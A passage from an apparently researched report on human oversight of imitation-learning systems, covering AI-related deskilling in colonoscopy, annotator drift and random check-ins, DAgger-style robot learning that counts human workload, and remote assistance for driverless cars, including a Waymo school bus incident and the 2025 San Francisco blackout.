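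Reading the items doesn't reveal why an answer changed either. Abercrombie and colleagues had two postdoctoral researchers classify items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. The two often disagreed, and on one task their agreement was barely better than chance. Their final classifications didn't explain which items had received inconsistent answers.

### Endoscopists before and after an AI aid

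Loss of skill is easier to study when there is a right answer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. It then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

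| | Before the tool | After, tool off | After, tool on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If it reflects a real loss of ability, an imitator that kept learning from these doctors would learn to miss more adenomas.

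The last column of the table shows that detection with the tool on was lower than it had been before the doctors had the tool, which makes the result harder to explain. That difference could be due to chance, and so could the three-point gap between days with the tool and days without it. The doctors may have become worse at detection, with the tool only partly making up for it, or something else may have reduced detection on all days.

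Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested workload as an explanation, since tired or hurried doctors might find less. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, but that increase probably exaggerates the extra work. The study counted diagnostic examinations, and Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may therefore have been doing diagnostic examinations in place of screening ones.

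That exchange could have changed which patients they saw. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but was also slightly younger. The researchers could adjust for sex and age, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation, because the study compared an autumn with a winter.

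The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, whose drop could be due to chance. By these figures, the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were highest to begin with, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so any extra misses were probably among less dangerous growths.

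Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this shift becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the ability to work without the tool. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

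Alternating days allows a fair comparison of examinations with and without the tool, but it can't show whether access to the tool changed how doctors perform without it, because every doctor in the later period was using it on other days. To test that, researchers would have to give the tool to some doctors and not others at random, then test both groups without it. Both groups would experience the same season and changes in workload, so a difference between them would be evidence that the tool caused it.

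### Studies that found no loss

Later evidence from Norway is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI aid. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. Among inexperienced doctors, it went from 31.9 to 39.5 and then 36.3 per cent, but after adjustment the first and last figures did not differ significantly.

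The trial included only six experienced doctors, so it could not rule out a considerable loss. The confidence interval for their before-and-after comparison extends to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also did not count smaller polyps. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the aid altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any effect might be temporary. Demonstrators are in a position closer to that of the Polish doctors, because they have no period away from the imitator.

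*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years with an AI aid in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, welcomes this result but notes that developers of the aid were on the research team. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

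All these doctors continued to carry out examinations themselves. A demonstrator whose imitator handles 96 per cent of the decisions gets much less practice, so her situation is more like that of the accountants in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). They had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That system did not use AI, and the account gives no error rates, but it suggests that long disuse can lower people's performance by more than a few percentage points.

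van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. The daily block of consecutive decisions that Bainbridge's advice implies for a demonstrator would serve the same purpose.

### When somebody else takes over

Replacing an employee can suddenly change a team's answers. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators decided whether online texts contained stigma about mental illness. Three experienced annotators gave the same answer 62 per cent of the time in one round. In the next, a newcomer worked with two returning annotators, and agreement fell to 39 per cent. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7 per cent of the texts, while the other two found it in 30.0 and 24.7 per cent.

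We can't tell from one newcomer how much turnover usually matters. Abercrombie and colleagues' results suggest that it might matter little on difficult cases, where people agreed with others only 7.5 percentage points less often than with themselves. But ordinary inconsistency goes in both directions and partly cancels out, whereas the newcomer consistently applied a lower threshold. If a new refund clerk were that much stricter, an imitator that learned from her would eventually refuse many more requests, even though nobody had decided to change the policy.

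Turnover is at least easy to record, because the designers can include the name of the person on duty in the imitator's observations. Its models can then allow for differences between people. Someone must still decide whose standards apply on the steps the imitator handles alone. Turnover also breaks fairness if people leave because they are called so rarely that they find the job dull.

A replacement who learns the job with the imitator's help may never become as skilled as her predecessor. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by Anthropic researchers in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The assisted group did especially badly on questions about finding errors. This is a reason to train new demonstrators without the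 imitator's help, though the trial tested only what people learned in one session and doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills.

### People who adapt to their AI

The imitator can also change a demonstrator's opinions. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, told Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the relationship between doctors and AI is a two-way process. Doctors supply the data that shape the AI's answers, and the AI seems to affect how doctors behave.

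Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in a letter printed alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues. When doctors had an AI aid, they moved their eyes over a shorter distance and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that doctors wait for the machine's markings instead of searching systematically. Shorter eye movements are consistent with that, but could also reflect more efficient searching. The experiment measured doctors while the aid was running, so it doesn't show that the habit lasts.

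Doctors may also come to look for whatever the machine is good at finding. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about Okumura and colleagues' data, points out that doctors in rooms without the aid found significantly more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the aid draws attention away from serious growths and towards trivial ones. The differences are too large to be chance, but the study did not assign patients to rooms at random. Even after statistical matching, the rooms without the aid may have had sicker patients.

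These medical findings concern attention rather than opinion. The closest evidence on opinion is Schroeder and colleagues' finding that a language model's suggestions changed the labels people chose. They did not test whether this effect would last for months after the suggestions were removed. If it did, the imitator's early guesses could become the demonstrator's real views, and the imitator would then learn those views from her as if they had always been hers.

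### Random check-ins

An imitator has no reason to query the demonstrator when all its models predict her old behaviour, so detecting drift requires sending her some decisions at random. She should decide without seeing what the imitator would have done, and the software can then compare her answers with the imitator's.

Say the software sends her one decision in 1,000, and her judgement has changed on 1 per cent of decisions. The chance that any given decision is both checked and affected is

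$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The first answer to reveal the change therefore comes after 100,000 decisions on average, with a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than 300,000. The travel agency simulation had about 12,300 client decisions in each run, so the average wait would be about eight runs.

In that time, the imitator handles about 1,000 affected decisions in the old way. This number depends only on how often the software checks in. If the change affected 10 per cent of decisions, the first contradictory answer would arrive ten times sooner, but affected decisions would also accumulate ten times as fast. The operator has to double the check-ins to halve the number.

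The calculation assumes that the demonstrator otherwise never contradicts the imitator. If ordinary inconsistency makes her contradict it 5 per cent of the time, 100 check-ins produce about five contradictions unrelated to the change and one that reflects it, so the first contradiction is much more likely to be a false alarm.

Several contradictions on the same type of case are more informative. Suppose requests for vegetarian restaurants make up 1 per cent of the agent's decisions, and before any check-ins the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the human having reversed her opinion on all of them. A contradictory answer to such a request is almost certain if she has changed her mind and has a 5 per cent chance if she hasn't, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of a change by about 20. The odds are still 50 to 1 against a change after one contradictory answer, but 8 to 1 in favour after three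 and 160 to 1 in favour after four. Collecting four such answers takes about 400,000 decisions.

If nobody can tell which cases are affected, the only sign is a rise of about one percentage point in her overall rate of contradiction. A single contradiction is then very weak evidence, because when the rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent, each contradiction multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and each agreement lowers them slightly. The table gives the approximate number of check-ins needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

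| Usual rate of contradiction | Rate after the change | Check-ins needed | Decisions, if one in 1,000 is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 500 | 500,000 |
| 5% | 6% | 3,100 | 3.1 million |
| 26% | 27% | 12,000 | 12 million |

The top row is close to the consistency of the Latin expert, and the bottom row is close to that of the workers studied by Abercrombie and colleagues. Most random check-ins are easy cases, so a skilled demonstrator should be nearer the top row. Even so, a business that makes a few thousand decisions a year could not detect a change of this size by checking one in 1,000 of them. It would have to check a much larger share or accept noticing only large changes.

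Okumura and colleagues tracked their doctors with cumulative-sum analysis, which would also suit check-ins. If the usual contradiction rate were 5 per cent, the software would add 0.95 to a running total for each contradiction and subtract 0.05 for each agreement. While the rate stayed at 5 per cent, the total would fluctuate around zero. If the rate rose to 6 per cent, the total would climb by an average of one point per 100 check-ins, or about 31 points over 3,100 check-ins, compared with random variation of about 12.

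The operator can't tell from a rising total what caused the rise. The operator could ask the demonstrator for her reasons and test her skill on cases with known outcomes. Giving her old cases again would show how much her answers have changed. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses this method, with the same people labelling the same texts before and after their main work.

To detect whether a demonstrator has adapted to the imitator, the operator also needs old cases that she answered before it started work. Check-ins can't reveal this because, as her judgement moves towards the imitator's predictions, she contradicts it less often and the running total falls.

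## Robot-learning experiments that count the human's time

So far, the demonstrator's workload has been estimated by multiplying the 487 queries in the travel agency simulation by a guess at the minutes each would take. Robot researchers have measured it more directly. They build robots that copy a person's movements and ask her for help when they have difficulty, then count the interruptions and the steps she has to do herself.

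Collecting more examples beforehand is not enough, because small errors compound. A robot that has drifted off course faces a situation the person never demonstrated, so its next action is likely to be worse. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). With an error rate of one in 1,000, a 100-step task could involve up to ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

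Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act while the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner gets into. The learner then retrains on all the data collected so far and acts again. Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space. When the learner trained only on the expert's own laps, adding more laps did not help, because they were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. But a lap contains about 1,000 steering decisions, so the expert had to supply roughly 15,000 answers. Later methods try to get the same benefit from far fewer answers.

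### Fewer and longer interruptions

SafeDAgger, one of these methods, trains a second network to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the person's by more than a set threshold. The person takes control when the network predicts a large difference and gives it back as soon as the network predicts a small one. Near the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses one threshold for handing control to the person and a lower one for returning it to the robot. The person still takes over when the predicted difference between her actions and the robot's is large. While she is in control, the robot measures the actual difference by comparing her actions with what it would have done, and it resumes only when that difference falls below the lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds keeps control from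 switching constantly between the person and the robot.

They define the load on the person as

$$B = L\cdot C + D$$

where C is the number of times control changes hands in either direction, L is the time each change costs, and D is the number of steps she performs, with one step as the unit of time.

Suppose the human has to perform ten steps, and needs 30 seconds after each interruption to work out what is going on. She spends 300 seconds reorienting herself if the robot makes ten one-step queries, but 60 if it makes two five-step queries. The ten steps themselves take equally long either way. In practice, longer queries tend to include some steps that the robot could have managed, so she performs more steps in total.

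Hoque and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. It learned from 20 demonstrations, then made ten attempts under each rule.

| | No help | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Changes of control | – | 53 | 21 |
| Human steps | – | 34 | 43 |
| Robot steps | 119 | 108 | 47 |

Under LazyDAgger, the person performed nine more steps but was interrupted about 16 fewer times. At 30 seconds per interruption, that saves about eight minutes, so the extra steps would have to take about 53 seconds each to cancel the gain. The robot still relied heavily on the person, who performed nearly half of all the steps.

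The results were more mixed for three simulated walking and running robots. LazyDAgger cut changes of control by 79, 56 and 46 per cent, but on two of the robots it reduced the total load only if each change took longer than 4.3 steps on one and 7.6 on the other. A trained program acted as the supervisor, so no person had to reorient.

Both of LazyDAgger's failures with the cloth happened because the robot did not query the person when its action differed greatly from what she would have done. Longer queries can't prevent such failures, because the query never starts.

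The saving also depends on successive steps sharing the same context. A robot that needs help with one corner of a cloth may well need it with the next, but the travel agent's next request may come from a different client. Where the context carries over, Cohen and colleagues' imitator could lengthen its queries without weakening the limit on each step, because the demonstrator would choose the extra actions herself. It could not also adopt LazyDAgger's method of adding random noise to the person's movements during training so that the robot sees more situations, because the noise could produce an action the demonstrator would never take.

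### A budget for interruptions

*ThriftyDAgger*, the same group's next method (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), lets the person choose how often she is willing to be interrupted, such as in 1 per cent of steps. The robot trains five networks on different samples of her demonstrations and treats a situation as novel if the networks propose very different actions. Another network estimates the risk that the robot will fail to complete the task. The robot sets its thresholds so that only the most novel 1 per cent and the riskiest 1 per cent of the situations it has been in would trigger a query. It takes control back once its action is close to hers and the risk is below the median.

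The budget limits the number of interruptions but not their length. In one test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg, with a person helping by keyboard. The table covers each method's 10,000 training steps and the tests that followed, but not the 30 initial demonstrations. In HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" method, the person watches continuously and decides when to take over.

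| | Interruptions | Human steps | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

With a budget of 1 per cent, the person controlled the robot for 42 per cent of its training. ThriftyDAgger therefore received more than twice as much teaching as HG-DAgger and four times as much as LazyDAgger, which may explain part of its higher success rate. When the trained robot worked with help available, the person still performed 20 per cent of the steps.

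The need for help fell further on a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs. With ThriftyDAgger, the person performed 23 per cent of the 1,500 training steps but 2.4 per cent of the steps afterwards, in six interruptions over 15 attempts. All 15 attempts succeeded, compared with 12 out of 15 when the robot worked alone. With HG-DAgger, the person's share fell similarly, from 20 to 3.6 per cent. Evidently, a robot can quickly learn to need less help when the task starts in nearly the same way each time, as it did here.

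Hoque and colleagues also measured people's time in seconds. Ten participants each looked after three simulated robots doing the ring task while playing a matching-pairs memory game. When a chime sounded, they had to leave the game and help. The figures are averages for one session of about ten minutes with each method.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
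| Human steps | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Seconds spent operating a robot | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session in seconds | 613 | 610 | 626 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs found in the card game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

In a fourth session, with HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots continuously and had no time for the game. The robots completed 5.1 tasks, fewer than when participants waited for ThriftyDAgger's queries. Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 58 per cent of the session operating robots, or about 40 seconds per completed task. At that rate, five or six robots would occupy one person completely. With three, the robots already spent 7 per cent of their steps waiting for help. The study had no session in which participants did the whole task by hand, so it can't show how much labour the robots saved.

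Switching between tasks seems to have taken these participants little time. Dividing the pairs they found by the time they had left for the game gives 6.4 pairs a minute with SafeDAgger, 6.5 with LazyDAgger and 7.6 with ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, yet they played about as fast between interruptions. Its average interruption lasted 20 seconds, including about ten steps of work, so reorientation must have taken far less than the 30 seconds in the example above. The participants did find SafeDAgger more frustrating, and with only ten of them the study could have missed a modest slowdown. A ring and a peg on a screen also need almost no explanation, whereas a query about an angry client or a chemical plant would take longer to understand, and these experiments include nothing comparable.

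A budget also changes what a query indicates, because ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds relative to the robot's own past. If most of the robot's situations have been dangerous, it queries the person only in the worst of them, and if it has become nearly perfect, it still queries her in the least good ones. A sudden deterioration does trigger extra queries, because the thresholds change only between attempts. Hoque and colleagues suggest setting a lower budget at night, when fewer people are available. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would lose its guarantee under such a limit, because ruling out a query amounts to removing the demonstrator for that step.

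### A few people for many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to share a small group of people among a large fleet of robots. At every step, the system gives each robot a priority. A person who starts helping a robot stays with it for a minimum number of steps, and anyone who is free goes to the unattended robot with the highest priority. In the version that did best, stuck robots come first, then uncertain ones, then those likely to get stuck. Early on, however, the system leaves stuck robots where they are and uses people's time for teaching.

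To compare such rules, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort. For N robots and M people it is

$$\text{ROHE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{R}{1+H}\right]$$

where R is the fleet's total reward, such as the number of completed tasks, and H is the total time people spend helping.

The measure leaves out standby cost, the cost of having people available whether or not a robot needs them, because H counts only the time they spend helping. Since the formula multiplies by M, hiring more people raises the return even if they do nothing. With 100 robots, 10 people, 1,000 completed tasks and 100 units of help, the return is about 1. With 20 people and nothing else changed, it is about 2, although the wage bill has doubled. The formula measures what the fleet achieves relative to the average load on each person, which is useful for preventing overwork but not for deciding whether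 the arrangement pays.

In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, who were again trained programs, the best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues then tested what the robots had learned by letting them work without further guidance, except that supervisors restarted any that got stuck.

| Completed tasks | Best priority rule | Random priorities | Supervisor program |
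|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 771 | 746 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 257 | 207 | 293 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 6,033 | 7,360 | 21,609 |

On the robot-hand task, which was the hardest, the fleet learned more when supervisors were assigned to robots at random than when the priority rule assigned them. A rule that uses people's time efficiently during training may therefore not minimize the work they have to do later.

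The number of supervisors also mattered. In the walking tasks, 100 robots fell faster than a single supervisor could put them back on their feet. Fifty supervisors achieved little more than 25, and ten gave the highest return.

In the only test with real robots, two of the researchers supervised four arms that pushed small blocks towards a target. The best rule still outperformed the others, but only slightly. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the margin was small partly because people vary. If two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, and the robot then counts as uncertain even though it has nothing to learn. Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this problem in principle, because it stops querying the demonstrator once its models all predict that she chooses each push half the time.

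Fleet-DAgger also assumes that people move between robots instantly and always understand the situation they find. It therefore leaves out the burden of switching, which LazyDAgger was designed to reduce.

### Corrections during deployment, 2025 and 2026

Recent systems ask people for help during real work and learn from their corrections. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) had robots pour marbles into a bowl, hang up a mug, put a mango in a drawer and fold a towel. A detector compares each attempt with 50 human demonstrations of the task. If the attempt differs too much from all of them, the robot joins a queue and the next free operator takes control. Over three rounds of work with retraining in between, they report that the rate of human intervention fell by more than half compared with earlier methods that needed constant supervision, and that success rose more than fourfold.

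They also report that the detector is nearly 95 per cent accurate, averaging the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it leaves alone. Suppose both shares are 95 per cent. When half of all attempts fail, 19 out of 20 queries concern a real failure. When the robot has improved and only one attempt in 100 fails, about five queries in six are false alarms. Real problems are then rarer among the operator's queries, and people in the baggage-screening experiments missed more of them when they were rarer.

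In a block-insertion task on a real robot, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports that people controlled the robot for 5 per cent of the steps under its own method, 6 per cent under HG-DAgger and 26 per cent under EnsembleDAgger, which queries the person when several networks disagree. In simulation the figures were 6, 20 and 27 per cent respectively. The difference in labour between the new method and HG-DAgger on the real robot is larger than one percentage point, because HG-DAgger's supervisor also has to watch the other 94 per cent of the steps.

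Other systems make each correction easier. *FlowCorrect* (2026) lets a person nudge the arm briefly instead of taking it over, on the grounds that full takeovers amount to operating the robot by remote control. With *RoboPrompt* (2026), the robot follows the person's input closely at first and gradually returns to its own policy. Retraining the robot on a filtered set of these attempts improved progress on real tasks and reduced human intervention. *Training in Deployment* (2026) aims to make corrections useful sooner by giving the robot an updated policy between attempts in the same session.

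Human corrections are not always good. In a study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of operating robots remotely watched a simulated robot learn three tasks and stepped in when it seemed to be failing. By the study's reference measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as soft guidance, and *ROVE* (2026) likewise assumes that interventions on humanoid robots vary in quality. A robot can take that approach because its designers can check whether it completed the task, but an imitator has no such check and would learn to reproduce bad corrections along with good ones.

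### Resets, short sessions and willing helpers

Nearly all these experiments let the robot start again. The racing game puts a fallen kart back on the track. If ARMADA's robot spills the marbles, it returns to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. In the ring simulation, time stops until the person presses a key, so a slow answer does no harm. Cohen and colleagues' imitator has to work without restarts or pauses.

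The sessions were also too short to test how people perform on standby. ThriftyDAgger's participants heard a chime about once every 80 seconds, so they had no time to forget what the robots were doing or lose their skill at operating them. They had agreed to respond at once, and the supervisors in the block-pushing test were researchers working on their own project, whereas an employee might ignore the chime.

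None of these methods has a proof that it limits disasters, as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does, so their safety has to be judged from trials, and the trials are small. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 of its assisted attempts, but at 95 per cent confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, with somebody on call for all of them.

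## Remote staff who advise driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the largest public case of machines that refer uncertain decisions to a human. They offer better evidence than robot trials with a handful of supervisors, which can't show how a permanent staff copes with thousands of machines on public streets. When a car encounters something its software can't interpret, it sends a question to a remote worker, who may be on another continent.

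When Cohen and colleagues' imitator queries its demonstrator, her choice becomes the action, whereas a driverless car receives only advice. At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, remote agents respond to specific requests, and the car decides whether to use the answer, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The company has not published its rule for when a car should ask, so outsiders cannot prove anything about how often cars ask or what a car might do without asking. The car also has no single demonstrator to copy, because each request goes to whichever qualified agent is free.

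What a car does while it waits matters too. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about remote staff. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, a fallback that Cohen and colleagues' imitator lacks.

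Another of the seven, Motional, comes somewhat closer to imitation learning. It told Markey that its cars propose a plan for an agent to approve or replace, and that these reviewed plans can become training data. About 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. Motional attributes the drop to improvements in lane changing and avoidance. This fits an imitator that stops requesting help with cases it has learned, but the figures are shares of all sessions, so they don't show how far the total number fell.

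### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. In the robot experiments, five or six robots threading rings onto pegs would have taken up all of one person's time. Waymo's agents can cover more machines because the cars do nearly all the driving themselves. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an exchange typically lasts only seconds, and the agent then returns to a common pool.

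The figure of 70 is the number of agents on duty at any one time. Filling one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so Waymo would need to employ nearly 300 agents working 40-hour weeks.

Waymo does not disclose how often its cars ask for help, but its staffing limits how often people can answer. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend an average of at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on each ride. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could give at most three or four answers per ride. The true number is probably well below this, since a service that kept its agents busy every second would have long queues.

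The number of requests could still be much higher, because Waymo says its cars resolve a "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. A car may send a request early, while it still has time to work out the answer itself. Waymo therefore argues that the raw number of requests shows little about how well its cars drive. That is reasonable, but the number of answers that changed what a car did would show much more, and Waymo withheld that too.

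*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report on the inquiry, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo also classed its ratio of agents to cars as confidential, though it gave both totals in the same letter. The ratio in actual use is probably lower than 43 cars per agent, because parked or charging cars rarely need advice.

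### Network delay and response time

Waymo's median one-way transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from those abroad. These figures exclude the time it takes to assign the request to somebody, look at the scene and choose an answer. Waymo says only that the whole process takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

Markey had asked how long it takes, on average and at worst, for a person to begin dealing with a car's request. The companies that gave figures mostly gave network delays instead. The table combines their letters with what they later told his office.

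| Company | One-way network delay | Where the staff work | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 | Michigan | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 back | Nevada | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | 7½ hours plus breaks |
| Waymo | 150 ms, or 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | About 9 hours |
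| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | United States | Not given |

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a safety concern and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Six of the companies say their staff don't drive the cars. Tesla's staff can, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has used it only in training. When staff only give advice, network delay is a small part of the wait. If an answer takes ten seconds in all, a round trip to the Philippines accounts for half a second, and moving the agent to Arizona would save a fifth of a second.

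Qualifications also vary. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, and no other company uses staff abroad. Only Waymo's agents in the United States handle collisions and other emergencies. Waymo requires its agents to requalify every six months. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days.

May Mobility gives agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which is close to the schedule that experiments on vigilance support. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time and passes their work to others. This arrangement suits agents who answer short questions one after another and need much less time to prepare than a driver taking back the wheel. But Waymo judges its agents by handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage hurried answers unless it checks correctness well.

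### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. A case under investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, casts doubt on this. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings.

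On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

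Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture because of network delay. Both seem unlikely, because the agent worked in the United States, where Waymo's network delay is shortest, and the stop arms stayed out while the car waited. Simple human error is a more likely explanation, although the investigation has not settled the cause.

The Austin case also shows that the car's ability to reject advice gives the least protection when the car most needs a person's help. Waymo describes a car that delayed following an agent's suggested route because it had detected an approaching cyclist. That car could check the route against its sensor data. The car in Austin requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had no reliable basis for rejecting the answer.

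### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the resulting loss of traffic lights over a large area tested remote assistance. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars operated without notable difficulty. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added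 to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

Waymo stresses in its letter to Markey that its cars usually resolve their own questions before an agent responds. In its filing, however, it describes cars that wait at dark traffic signals until an agent has dealt with the request. One stopped car may be safe, but a line of them blocks the street for everyone, including emergency services.

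Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout. They also made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, so it is not a count of unanswered requests.

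At a hearing on 9 January, the company's representative would not say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily disclosed the total three weeks later.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, summarised a March hearing at which city officials described the consequences. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

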